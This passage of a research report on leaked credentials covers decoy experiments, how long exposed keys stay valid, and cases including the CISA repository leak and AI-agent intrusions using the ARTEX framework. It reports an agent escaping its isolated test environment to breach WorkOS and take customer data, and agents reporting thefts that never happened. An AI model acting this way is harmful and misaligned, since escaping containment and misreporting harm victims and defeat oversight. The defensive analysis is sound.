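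According to Cybernews, Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the agents were in contact with the decoys until mid-November. It says their methods included exploiting known software flaws, default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files. A coding agent that sets up a service in a hurry could easily leave any of the last three behind.

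The notes name hundreds of targets, but Amazon stressed that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them. They may have only scanned some. Amazon also couldn't verify every result in the notes, and language models sometimes report successes that didn't happen. The notes are good evidence of how the agents worked and what they were looking for, but much weaker evidence of how many organisations lost keys.

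### Medical servers that nobody scanned for

Decoys can also show where outsiders don't look. For *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026), Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues ran a decoy from November 2024 to August 2025. It supported three hospital protocols: DICOM, which carries X-rays and other medical images; HL7, which passes patient data between a hospital's systems; and FHIR, the newer, web-based successor to HL7.

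DICOM has a separate command for almost every stage from scanning a server to abusing it. C-ECHO checks whether the server responds, C-FIND searches its records by patient name or date, C-GET copies the images, and C-STORE adds new files, which could be fake. In nine months the decoy received 3,425 DICOM requests from 1,283 addresses. About 87% were C-ECHO and 12% (about 420) were C-FIND. Only about ten were of any other kind. Some of the traffic came from the search engines Shodan and Censys, and some from addresses that the researchers couldn't attribute to anyone.

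Nobody sent the decoy an HL7 or FHIR request, although it offered three HL7 services and 14 FHIR endpoints, so p in the discovery formula was close to zero for these protocols during those months. But in October 2025 the same researchers found authentication flaws in 903 HL7 and 242 FHIR services by scanning the internet, which a criminal could also have done.

The decoy had a single address at a German hosting company and didn't look like a hospital. It could detect sweeps of the whole internet just as well, but the result can't be applied to an HL7 server that visibly belongs to a clinic, because someone who wanted that clinic's data would start from its name, as the visitors to the company buckets did.

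Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, ran Dicompot, a ready-made decoy of a DICOM medical server, for 324 days at a cloud provider and on their university's network. Its raw logs overstated activity by up to 83% because it recorded unrelated connections, such as scans for other things, as DICOM sessions. The figures from Brüggemann and colleagues should be less affected, since they count specific DICOM commands.

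After removing the noise, Yaben and colleagues found that most of the actors who sent a C-ECHO never went on to take data. They suspect that skilled actors recognised the decoy and left. Dicompot is easy to recognise because its files lack realistic patient details and it doesn't imitate a login. But the log can't distinguish these actors from someone running a harmless survey. The researchers' own scan of the internet, for example, stopped at C-ECHO for ethical reasons.

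In their scan, a filter for honeypots and other misleading responses removed 39% of the apparent exposure, so an outsider can spot at least some decoys. A thief could use a similar filter to avoid them, as the thieves in Unit 42's experiment apparently did with their blocklist.

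## How long exposures last and how many copies remain

Researchers decide when a decoy's exposure ends, but a real exposure lasts until the owner notices it and acts. Large measurements of real leaks show that this often takes months or years.

Meli and colleagues ran the first large study of secrets leaked in public GitHub repositories. Starting in April 2018, they checked the secrets they had found hourly for the first day and daily after that. Owners had removed about 6% within an hour, 12% within a day and 19% within 16 days. Most of these removals came on the first day, and secrets that lasted longer tended to stay. The researchers never tried the secrets, so they couldn't tell how many of the remaining 81% still worked. They found that whenever an owner had deleted a secret but kept the repository, the secret was still in the repository's history.

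### A year on public websites

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched websites instead of code repositories. They ran the secret scanner TruffleHog over the front pages of about 10 million websites, taken from the September 2025 edition of HTTP Archive, a public collection that records everything a browser downloads when it opens a page. The scanner flagged about 2 million strings as possible keys to 14 services, including AWS, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. The researchers tested the strings with harmless requests to those services, and 1,748 worked, fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the others had never been keys. For example, the scanner's pattern for GitHub tokens also matches many tracking numbers.

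Most of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to a visitor's browser. Many sites use a build tool that combines their scripts into one file and can replace the name of a setting with its value. A key that appears nowhere in the source code can therefore end up in a file that every visitor downloads. One company told the researchers that it had mistakenly named an internal token `PUBLIC_CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN`, so the build tool had published it. An AI agent that renames a setting to get rid of an error could make the same mistake, though the study doesn't show who or what wrote the code.

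To find out how long the keys had been public, the researchers searched older editions of the archive for the first 15 characters of each key. They checked nine points going back up to five years. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months, ranging from one month to 60. The standard deviation was 14 months, so a few very old keys raise the average, and the typical key had probably been online for less than a year.

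The 12-month figure is the age of keys that were still online, so their full lifetimes must be longer. But a snapshot also misses most short exposures. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 keys appear on websites every month, of which 90 disappear after one month and ten after 60. The average key then lasts 6.9 months. On any given day, though, about 90 short-lived keys and 600 long-lived ones are online, and their average age is 26 months. The 12-month figure is therefore a good estimate of how long a working key found today has been public, but a poor estimate of how long a key that leaks today will stay public.

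Demir and colleagues also report that the number of exposed keys fell by only 10% in the first month, and conclude that few owners react promptly. They may be right, but their sample is weak evidence for this because it missed most of the owners who did react promptly. A key that appeared in March and was gone by April couldn't be in a sample drawn in September. The GitHub study tracked leaks from the day it found them, so its figure of 19% removed within 16 days is the better measure of early removal, although it is eight years old and concerns a different kind of site.

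Keys for Slack (workplace chat) and Bitly (link shortening) had been public the longest. AWS and Azure keys had been public for less time, perhaps because cloud providers look for leaked keys and restrict or disable them. Exposures of OpenAI keys also looked short, but the service is too new for many old keys to exist.

### The same secrets, tested again

GitGuardian retested the secrets on public GitHub that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. These tests directly measure how long exposed secrets stay valid, whether or not the owner has since hidden the file.

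The percentages apply only to secrets that worked when GitGuardian first checked them. Help Net Security's headline, *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*, leaves out this condition, as do parts of GitGuardian's own report. The group excludes keys that were revoked before the first check and the many passwords that GitGuardian can't test. GitGuardian doesn't say how many secrets are in this group, so the precision of the figures is unknown.

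The decline in the number of working secrets has become slow. At most about 9% of the secrets that worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later. At that rate, half of those that worked in January 2026 would still work in 2033.

GitGuardian thinks many teams avoid replacing leaked secrets because doing so might break something. The same password may be in a build system, several repositories and a supplier's settings, and whoever revokes it has to find and update every copy first. Some owners may never have learned of the leak, but that can't explain every case, because GitGuardian automatically emails a commit's author when it finds a secret, and it sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025.

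Website certificates expire, so an owner who leaks a certificate's private key and does nothing is eventually safe. In 2025 GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them to website certificates. About half of the keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025. Fewer than one in ten of the organisations GitGuardian warned replied, and the remaining certificates stayed valid until the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them.

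### How Truffle Security drew its sample

Truffle Security's August 2026 study of AWS keys gives the longest times of all, but its figures come from several different groups of keys.

| Finding | Keys it is based on |
|---|---|
| One in six is a root key, with full control of the account | 64,024 keys, found in public places since August 2022 |
| 43% turned up more than once | The same 64,024 |
| 88% still work | 10,616 keys for which Truffle Security had complete credentials |
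| The median age is five years | 2,903 working keys that could look up their own creation date |
| 94% of company keys have full control of the account | 817 working keys that Truffle Security could link to a business |

Truffle Security counted the five years from the day the owner created the key, so they don't measure how long it was exposed. Its scanners had been collecting for only four years, so more than half of these keys were already at least a year old when the collection began. A key created in 2019 may have leaked that year or last month. Because old keys can leak too, the fact that only 25 of the 2,903 keys were less than a month old is not enough to conclude, as Truffle Security does, that almost none had leaked recently.

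The 2,903 keys aren't typical either. A key can be used to look up its own creation date only if its permissions allow it, and Truffle Security notes that administrators' keys and keys that AWS has quarantined are therefore overrepresented. The owners of the quarantined keys didn't act on a warning, so the 2,903 keys are probably older than average.

The 88% figure has a similar weakness. All 64,024 keys worked when the scanners first found them, but Truffle Security rechecked only 10,616, about a sixth, and doesn't explain why it lacked complete credentials for the rest. If the rechecked keys are a representative sample, about 56,000 of the total still work, but nobody can tell whether the sample is representative.

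The study's title refers to corporate keys, but these are a small minority of the 9,308 keys that still worked. Truffle Security identified companies partly by using a key to read the account's contact details, which usually requires broad permissions. It therefore probably missed company keys with few permissions, so the 94% share with full control reflects the method more than how companies set permissions. The 768 company keys with full control still matter, because each one works and somebody could use it.

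### Where the copies are

Copies matter when an owner deletes a file without revoking the key in it, or when the file holds something the owner can't revoke.

| Copy | How it comes about | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version in a repository | Git keeps every version that somebody commits | The owner, by rewriting the history |
| Fork | Somebody copies the repository into their own account | Normally the fork's owner |
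| Container image | A build packs the file together with a program | The publisher, except on machines that have downloaded it |
| Web archive | A crawler saves the page | The archive's operator |
| Public link collection | A person or an email filter submits a link for a security check | The collection's operator |
| Training dataset | Somebody packages public code for training language models | The publisher, except on machines that have downloaded it |

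Hush Security found a deleted secret in an earlier version of 243 configuration files, or 3% of the files whose history it checked. An ordinary deletion always leaves the old version behind, so the 3% measures how often somebody had removed a secret this way, not how often deletion fails. The figure is probably too low, since Hush looked at no more than seven earlier versions. According to Help Net Security, Hush didn't test the secrets, so some owners may also have revoked them.

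A container image is a program packed with the files it needs to run on another machine. It consists of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer only hides it, much like deleting a file in a new commit to a repository. Anyone who unpacks the earlier layer can still read the file.

*Keys on Doormats* could date exposed keys from years back because HTTP Archive had kept the pages, and a thief can search the same public data. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) describes a similar problem in preprint archives, where researchers upload the source files of their papers and anything they include by accident becomes part of a permanent, searchable record.

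Services such as URLScan.io and VirusTotal check whether a web link is dangerous, and often publish the link with the result. Email filters submit links to these services automatically, so a private link can become public without anyone choosing to share it. This matters when the link itself gives access, as a password-reset link does.

Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, collected 6.1 million links from three such services, the Wayback Machine (a web archive) and text-sharing sites. Their program flagged 12,331 (0.2%) as probable leaks, including 26 live password-reset links and 12 open document-signing sessions. In manual checks of about 30 links per category, up to 15% were false alarms. Because the samples were so small, the true share in most categories could be nearly twice that.

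The researchers revisited 2,000 of the flagged links after 75 days, and 38% still opened without a login. They inspected 200 of these by hand to check that they still showed sensitive content. The links stopped working much faster than GitGuardian's secrets, probably in part because sites often give them an expiry date. Some last far longer. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) examined 701 links, sent in text messages, that exposed personal data, some more than two years after the message arrived. Older links may be underrepresented because few of the public sites that supplied the messages keep them longer than two years.

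Training datasets spread keys furthest. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing language models and data, Truffle Security found 8,482 working AWS keys in 3,394 public datasets, most of them snapshots of public code. Across all sources, it recorded 431,875 sightings of the 64,024 keys it found. Of those keys, 57% appeared only once, so the rest averaged about 14 sightings each. Some of those sightings may be repeats within one project, but finding one copy of a key doesn't mean it's the only one.

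Forks seem to matter less for secrets. Meli and colleagues found that only 0.11% of the repositories that leaked secrets were forked, compared with 47.5% of a random comparison group. Part of that gap may come from GitHub's code search, which generally excludes forks. Still, the conclusion that secrets rarely spread through forks is plausible, because most leaking repositories belong to one person and attract little interest.

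A single fork can keep exposed data public after the original is cleaned up, as one accident shows. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies package names that language models invent when they write code. A criminal can register such a name and upload malware under it, so the study's author privately warned the registry PyPI and a security firm. The next day, 30 April 2026, the full list was accidentally published in the project's public repository and an open archive.

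The author noticed the mistake after 84 days, on 23 July, and removed the list from the current version in August. The list stayed in the repository's history and in the archive until 7 November, when the author rewrote the history, closed the archived files and asked GitHub to delete its cached copies. By then there had been 20 downloads. A fork that a stranger made on 26 July, three days after the author noticed the mistake, still contains the list. It wouldn't if the author had rewritten the history on 23 July.

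### Minutes to find, years to repair

Outsiders often tried planted keys within minutes or days, yet in these measurements of real leaks the same kinds of keys go on working for months or years. The experiments measure how long outsiders take to find and try a key, while the leak measurements show how long owners take to disable one. An outsider's quick discovery doesn't force the owner to act, since a stolen key still works for its owner exactly as before.

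A program that searches for leaked keys runs day and night, and checking one more key takes almost no extra work. To repair a leak, a person must learn of it, recognise that it matters, find every program that uses the key, install a new key and only then revoke the old one. On 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware, GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Any of these copies may belong to a program that stops working when the secret changes.

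If a key stays on a website for a year and someone first finds it after three days, the finder can use it for 99% of that time. If the key stayed up for only a month, the finder could still use it for 90% of the time. So an owner gains little by just being faster than other owners at removing a key.

Demir and colleagues saw how much a warning speeds up repair when they emailed the owners of the keys they had found. More than half of the emails bounced, but the rest reached about 1,700 websites. Within two weeks, the number of keys still visible on the sites had halved. Much of the delay probably comes from owners not noticing the exposure, since 39 of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the warning hadn't known their keys were exposed.

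The warning had less effect on the keys themselves. After two weeks owners had revoked only 26% of them, and after almost six months 660 of 1,175 (56%) still worked. Meanwhile the number of visible keys had risen again, from 706 to 1,019. The researchers suspect that sites republished them by accident. This could easily happen if somebody removes a key from the finished file without correcting the setting that the build reads, because the next build will put the key back. An AI agent that rebuilds a site may republish a key in the same way.

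### Whether a surviving key was harmless

A sceptic could argue that a key that still works after four years can't have been very dangerous. If harvesters find keys within minutes, a dangerous key would have caused damage long ago and its owner would have revoked it.

A thief who uses a leaked key to start dozens of servers creates a large bill, which gives the owner a strong reason to revoke the key. Revoked keys drop out of any sample of keys that still work, so obvious abuse should be rarer among the keys that remain than among leaked keys in general. Because the worst cases are missing, such a sample can't show that leaking a key is usually harmless.

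Many surviving keys open very little. In the accounts whose costs Truffle Security could read, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents. Most of these accounts look like abandoned experiments, and their bills were too low for much cryptocurrency mining that month. But nine accounts had bills over $10,000, and Truffle Security doesn't say whether the owners or intruders were responsible. A low bill also doesn't mean an account contains nothing sensitive, since a small database of patient records costs little to run.

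Other surviving keys give broad access. The 119 GitHub tokens in *Keys on Doormats* gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Some gave access to none, and one gave access to 3,496. An AWS key on a public page gave root access to several services at a bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Another key belonged to a platform holding threat assessments of schoolchildren. These keys still worked when the researchers found them, so a key's survival doesn't prove that it gave little access.

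Perhaps nobody had found the keys. A key in a combined script file is harder to find than one on GitHub, since harvesters that scan only source code miss it. Even on GitHub, outsiders left many of Codatus' planted keys untouched. A key that has gone unfound only by luck is as dangerous as before, and each new dataset copy or better search method gives people another chance to find it.

The sceptic also assumes that owners notice when a stranger uses their key. The studies give reason to doubt this, because researchers tested each key by using it. GitGuardian tried its group of secrets in 2022 and again in 2025, and over 64% still worked in 2026, so those tests hadn't led the owners to revoke them. A harmless check is easier to overlook than theft, but a thief who copies a few files may leave little more evidence. Only 9.5% of the AWS accounts whose settings Truffle Security could read had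 any alert for unusual spending, and copying a small database might not trigger one.

Owners who check for misuse can miss the relevant evidence. One exposed GitHub key gave full access to the firmware of a radio transmitter that many makers of drones and toys use. The developer first said the key could only read public repositories, then acknowledged that it had full access, revoked it, reviewed the commit history and found no sign of malicious activity. The review is good evidence that nobody had altered the code in the repository, but it can't show whether anyone had copied the private code, because a commit history doesn't record downloads.

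The accidentally published list of package names allowed a more direct test of whether exposure leads to abuse. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* compared names on the list with similar unpublished names. Over about six months, outsiders registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The exposure had no visible effect, but with groups this small the test could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more. A working AWS key is also much easier to turn into money than an unregistered name, so the result is weak reassurance for anyone who has leaked a key.

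## Documented cases, from exposure to abuse

Samples of working keys show how long owners leave secrets exposed, but not what happened to any one owner. There is more detail in published accounts of four incidents, which involved a contractor for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks; an unnamed organisation that uses Microsoft's cloud; WorkOS, an American company that provides tools for software developers; and an engineer at AWS. In each incident, at least one of the six points is unknown.

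| Point | CISA contractor | Unnamed organisation | WorkOS | AWS engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 13 November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Morning of 13 January 2020 |
| Found | By 13 May 2026 | Within five minutes of the start of an agent's search | By 25 October 2026 | Within half an hour |
| Used | Two tests by researchers; hostile use unknown | Within the same five minutes | 25 October 2026 | Unknown |
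| Noticed by the owner | 15 May 2026 | Unknown | 30 October 2026 | 13 January 2020 |
| Closed | 15 May 2026 | Unknown | After discovery, exact time unknown | 13 January 2020 |
| Secret revoked | From about 17 May; some after 21 May 2026 | Unknown | After discovery, exact time unknown | Unknown |

### The cybersecurity agency's keys

A contractor created a public repository named "Private-CISA" in a personal GitHub account. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that the repository held administrator keys for AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, and a list of plaintext passwords for dozens of internal systems. The contractor had turned off the GitHub protection that blocks uploads of secrets.

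This was a person's mistake. Philippe Caturegli, who runs the security consultancy Seralys, suspects that the contractor used the repository to copy files between a work laptop and a home computer. CISA later said the repository was for "creating cloud infrastructure autonomously", but did not explain what it meant by "autonomously". Neither account mentions an AI agent.

The repository was public for 183 days, but not every secret in it was exposed for that long. Dylan Ayrey, who created the scanner TruffleHog, told KrebsOnSecurity that the worst of the secrets seem to have appeared in late April 2026, about three weeks before the exposure ended.

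Outsiders had found the leak before CISA heard of it. According to GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026), the firm's automated system had sent nine emails by 13 May to the contractor who had made the mistake. The Stack counts seven attempts to reach the account holder over about two months, so the first warning probably went out in March or April. Because GitGuardian's emails went to the contractor, CISA may never have seen them, although KrebsOnSecurity later reported that the agency had ignored nine alerts.

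On 14 May a GitGuardian researcher examined the repository, which he at first took for a hoax. He reported it through an official portal for security flaws and received only an automatic reply. The next day he asked Krebs for help, and at about 16:00 Central European Time GitGuardian reached CISA directly. The repository went offline that evening, about two hours after the direct contact if the 26 hours in GitGuardian's headline is correct, or eight if the American time zone in its text is correct.

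Revoking the keys took much longer. Caturegli found that the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. Truffle Security, in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, describes a different key that still worked on 20 May. It let its holder read all the code in the agency's GitHub organisation and change the repositories' settings. Krebs told CISA the same day, and by 21 May the key had stopped working, though some less powerful tokens still worked. Truffle Security dates the repository's takedown to 18 May, but GitGuardian's timeline and CISA's account point to 15 May, so the key kept working for about five days after the takedown.

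CISA had known since 15 May that the whole repository had leaked, yet it seems to have revoked this key only after somebody singled it out. The delay is easier to understand because the key was one of dozens of similar files, and a reader had to combine it with a number from another file to learn what it opened. Truffle Security counted more than ten different procedures, across at least six suppliers, for replacing everything in the repository. CISA also had no plan for a leak on GitHub and had to write one during the first days of the response.

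Most owners take even longer to revoke leaked secrets. Truffle Security tracked 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub, and 74% of them still worked after 31 days.

### What "no indication" can rest on

When Krebs published the story on 18 May, CISA told him there was "no indication that any sensitive data was compromised". The agency had known of the leak for three days and had not yet revoked all the keys. A statement made that early describes what investigators have found so far, and it would be true even if they had barely started looking.

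CISA made a stronger claim in July. In *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, it writes that its log analysis showed no use of the leaked credentials outside its own environments and no exposure of customer or mission data. Logs can support such a claim for a given key if the system that accepts the key records every sign-in and the records go back to November. CISA writes that it had the logs it needed. It also writes that it found more things to log during the investigation and has since added them, but it doesn't say which systems had lacked them.

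At least two outsiders did use the credentials. Caturegli tested the AWS keys and found that they gave high-privilege access to three GovCloud accounts. Truffle Security signed in to GitHub with the other key on 20 May. CISA's review mentions neither test. CISA may have recognised both and judged them harmless, or it may have meant something narrower by "outside", such as use against other organisations. If the logs did not record the tests, they could also have missed malicious use.

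CISA also can't tell from its own logs who copied the repository, because the repository belonged to the contractor's personal account. Truffle Security rebuilt it from public archives after it went offline, and others could have done the same. The files include a detailed map of the agency's cloud systems, which stays useful to an attacker after CISA has replaced every key. The statement that no sensitive data was compromised is therefore true only if this map doesn't count as sensitive.

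Ayrey thinks that criminals or foreign governments probably noticed the secrets too, since they watch the same GitHub feed as his company. He is inferring this from their habits, and nobody has published evidence of it in this case. The July review is reasonable evidence that nobody did anything conspicuous with the keys, but it does little to show who has the files. CISA seems to have assumed the worse possibility, because it replaced all credentials in every environment where the contractor had been an administrator, including credentials that had not leaked.

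### Five minutes from the middle of an intrusion

The middle of the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed on 5 November 2026 is known almost to the minute, but nothing is public about its beginning or end. The AI agent got into the organisation's key store within five minutes of starting its search by using a client secret, a password with which a program identifies itself to other services. Help Net Security adds that a batch of the agent's requests failed and that corrected ones succeeded about 28 seconds later. A skilled person could perhaps have fixed the error that quickly, but only by watching the attack as it ran.

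The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, as both Infobae and Thomas, in *Cinq minutes pour voler des données*, point out. That case was probably also among the fastest, since slower intrusions are less likely to make the news. An FBI alert cited by Help Net Security describes other intrusions by AI agents that took up to three hours to get from choosing a target to privileged access. Google reported one that went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. These times are all measured from different starting points, so they give a rough range at best.

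The agent was fast because the secret it used was valid. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, used AI agents to guess passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts, reaching 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute. Cybersecurity360 reports that Microsoft had recorded no successful sign-in after more than 151,000 failures.

Nobody has published how long the client secret had been on GitHub before the agent searched for it. If it had been there for a year, the owner had a year to revoke it and prevent the intrusion. But an owner who relied on spotting a suspicious sign-in had less than five minutes, because the five minutes included the agent's search. Nor has anyone published when the owner noticed the intrusion, or whether Microsoft had to point it out.

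It is also unclear which software the agent ran on. Help Net Security places the intrusion in a campaign built on ARTEX, the penetration-testing framework from GitGuardian's experiment, and Thomas also describes the 5 November report as being about ARTEX. Cybersecurity360 writes that Microsoft attributed the case to AI agents in general, and that this case did not involve ARTEX. But its article discusses a second Microsoft report, from 25 November. Judging by Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), that report mentions the five-minute case only as a further example, without naming ARTEX. Microsoft does name ARTEX in the title of its report on Storm-0940's attack on the software maker ConnectWise. The campaign's link to ARTEX is therefore fairly well supported, but this agent's link is less certain.

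### How attackers came to use ARTEX

ARTEX is an example of a release that its author couldn't take back. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a user called Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026 for authorised security tests. Attackers adopted it within weeks. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that somebody had used it to break into a South Korean finance company. The author denied any involvement and withdrew the code from public view, but by then more than 12,000 forks existed, along with translations and renamed versions.

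By November, Microsoft had seen at least six groups using ARTEX, some working for states and others for money. The operator sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft stresses that ARTEX uses only known attack techniques. It makes them easy to repeat, which helps attackers looking for any organisation with a leaked key more than those who need to get into a particular one.

Counting targets can exaggerate the damage. CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key moments. It confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, though other break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

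Some of the best evidence comes from attackers who left their own systems open. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX control panels reachable from the internet and ten installations that exposed their entire databases. One database recorded a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The operator set 292 objectives and then left the agents alone, and they exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings. The agents found serious flaws, but the campaign earned nothing, and they sometimes mistook a normal server reply for proof that they had stolen the money. Some of the successes described in the notes that Amazon's decoys collected may be mistaken in the same way.

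### WorkOS and the researcher's agent

In October 2026 a security researcher was using ARTEX to measure the abilities of AI agents. The agent was supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but it got out and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS. Nobody has published how it got out.

The way into WorkOS is better documented. Anyone on the internet could reach the application, which was meant only for employees. It accepted a predictable credential that developers had intended for tests on their own machines. WorkOS had also not yet moved the application from an older platform to a better-protected one. These human oversights had probably existed for some time before the agent arrived, although WorkOS has not said when they began.

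Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* puts the first confirmed access on 25 October and the mass retrieval of data on 30 October. Nothing limited how many records a visitor could request, and the company's monitoring raised no alarm. An employee noticed an unusual load on the system that day, but the download had already finished, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). The agent took customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and details of conversations with sales and support staff.

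WorkOS cut off access from the internet and replaced the credentials. Neither step could bring the data back, so the outcome depended on who had it. The researcher came forward and told the company that he had deleted the data and shared it with nobody. An independent forensic firm compared his technical records with WorkOS's logs and confirmed that his agent had carried out the intrusion. This is good evidence of who did it, but the deletion is harder to prove, because someone who hands over records of an attack can still keep a copy of the data.

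Others may also have used the same opening during the five days between first access and discovery, or earlier. WorkOS knows a lot about this visitor because he identified himself and his agent made thousands of requests, which caused a visible increase in load. Someone who had guessed the same credential earlier and read ten customer files would have caused no unusual load. WorkOS calls 25 October the first confirmed access, which leaves open the possibility of earlier access.

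### An older leak that ended well

An AWS engineer made much the same mistake as the CISA contractor, but the exposure was far shorter. On the morning of 13 January 2020, the engineer uploaded identity documents, passwords, AWS keys and private keys to a public GitHub repository. *Identity and Access Misstep* (Dissent, 2020) quotes the account of UpGuard, the security firm whose analysts found the repository within half an hour and told AWS's security team. The repository was no longer public by the end of the day.

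The repair was quick largely because the warning went to a team that could act on it. In the CISA case, nine warnings to the contractor's inbox had no result, but the repository came down within hours once the agency itself was told. Who received the first warning may explain much of the difference between one day and six months.

Still, others could have copied the engineer's files in the half hour before UpGuard noticed them. The thieves in Comparitech's experiment that year were much quicker than that. AWS did not yet have its quarantine policy. UpGuard reported that the repository was secured, but not when anyone revoked the keys. The identity documents could not be revoked in the same way. The leak ended well only in the sense that nobody has reported any harm from it.

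### Has anyone exploited an opening that an agent made?

There appears to be no public case in which outsiders exploited an opening that an AI agent is known to have made. People exposed the secrets at CISA and AWS, and people left the application at WorkOS open. Agents broke in at WorkOS and at the organisation in Microsoft's report. Nobody has published who put the client secret on GitHub in the case Microsoft reported, and it could have been a developer or a coding agent that committed a configuration file.

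The closest case to an agent-made exposure with known consequences happened at Meta. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The engineer followed the agent's flawed advice, which let employees see sensitive user data without authorisation. However, a person made the change, and the people who gained access worked for the company. Agents did publish the screenshots that Glow found, but Glow has not reported that any outsider used them.

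The lack of a known case is weak evidence that such exploitation is rare, because several things must happen before a case becomes public. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents make 1,000 dangerous openings and outsiders exploit 100 of them. If owners notice one intrusion in five, 20 are left. If investigators can trace half of those to the setting responsible, 10 are left. Logs often list the developer instead of the agent, so perhaps only two of the 10 show that an agent made the change. If one victim in four publishes such details, the 100 intrusions lead on average to half a published case, so finding none would be unsurprising.

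Some of these losses are larger when an agent caused the exposure than when a person did. A contractor can usually remember whether he uploaded a file, but a developer who let an agent work for an afternoon may not know that it opened a port, and the agent's record of the session may be gone by the time anyone asks. Investigators also have little reason to find out whether an agent was involved, because to stop an intrusion they need to know which key leaked, but not whether a person or a program typed it into the file.

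### Cases become public when somebody notices

The same stages decide which cases of any kind become known, and this makes the known ones unusual in several ways.

As with the keys on websites, long exposures are easier to catch than short ones. Reported cases therefore overrepresent exposures that lasted months and include almost none of the brief openings that agents make and then close. The 2020 case is an exception because UpGuard was monitoring GitHub continuously.

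Prominent victims also get more attention. Hardly any of the millions of secrets that leak on GitHub each year lead to a news story. The CISA leak did because the secrets belonged to the government's cybersecurity agency. If the clinic in the first section's example had leaked the same kinds of key, GitGuardian's program would have sent its automatic emails, and the leak would probably have received no further attention.

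Quiet thefts are also missing, because an intruder who signs in once with a valid secret, copies one table and leaves may never be detected. By contrast, WorkOS noticed its intruder through the load on a server, and Check Point could read the attackers' records because the attackers had left them open. Microsoft can see sign-ins across many customers, which helps it to recognise patterns that no single customer would.

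Because of these effects, the cases can't be used to estimate how often an exposure leads to abuse. Including the missing brief exposures would lower that rate, since most of them probably did no harm, and including the missing quiet thefts would raise it. Nobody knows which group is larger. A single well-documented case can still show that something is possible. The intrusion in Microsoft's report shows that an agent can turn a leaked secret into stolen data within five minutes.

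The AI agents caught so far may also be easier to catch than later ones. By default, ARTEX does nothing to hide its activity, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed". Google's researchers expect stealthier autonomous attacks within three to six months. If they are right, the number of reported cases could fall while the number of intrusions rises.

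## Establishing what happened, repairing it and preventing the next opening

When an owner finds an open bucket, two records could show what happened. A settings record shows who made the bucket public and when. An access record lists each request for the files inside, so it can show whether an outsider took any. The large cloud providers keep the settings record automatically, but they usually leave the access record off until the customer turns it on.

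### Where the access record is missing

AWS's CloudTrail service can log both changes to infrastructure and file reads. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, it leaves out file reads by default and charges extra to log them. *AWS CloudTrail*, a post on cloudonaut, a blog about AWS, describes how this limited an investigation of leaked keys. The log showed that nobody had used the keys to change the infrastructure, but not whether anybody had used them to download sensitive files.

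The post gives the price of the missing log entries as $0.10 per 100,000, so logging a bucket that gets a million reads a day costs about $1 a day, plus storage for the log. A bucket of customer files gets far fewer reads, so cost is a poor reason not to log them. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends logging reads for buckets that hold sensitive data.

An analysis from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found weak access management and missing logging in 80–98% of the accounts in its dataset. That range covers several problems, so the share of accounts without access records could be lower.

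Microsoft's Azure also leaves the logs for storage accounts off until the customer enables them, and *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and P, 2025) warns that investigators may lose evidence as a result. The logs record each caller's IP address, the file requested and whether the caller logged in.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* explains that these logs don't track access to public files, even if the owner has switched on the logging of reads. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says this helps protect the identities of people who use public resources. So making a bucket public also stops the audit log from recording who reads it. Google suggests using separate usage logs, but the owner has to set those up beforehand too.

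Even Google's settings record, which customers can't switch off, doesn't include a file's access list if somebody sets it while uploading the file. An agent that uploads a screenshot and makes it public in the same request may therefore leave no trace in the logs that Google keeps by default.

Smaller providers vary more. In *S3 Clones in the Neoclouds*, the cloud security company Wiz compares six services that accept the same commands as Amazon's S3. It checked in 2026 whether customers can make a bucket public and whether they can get a record of reads.

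| Provider | Can a customer make a bucket public? | Can the customer get an access record? |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Yes | Yes |
| DigitalOcean | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare | Yes | No |
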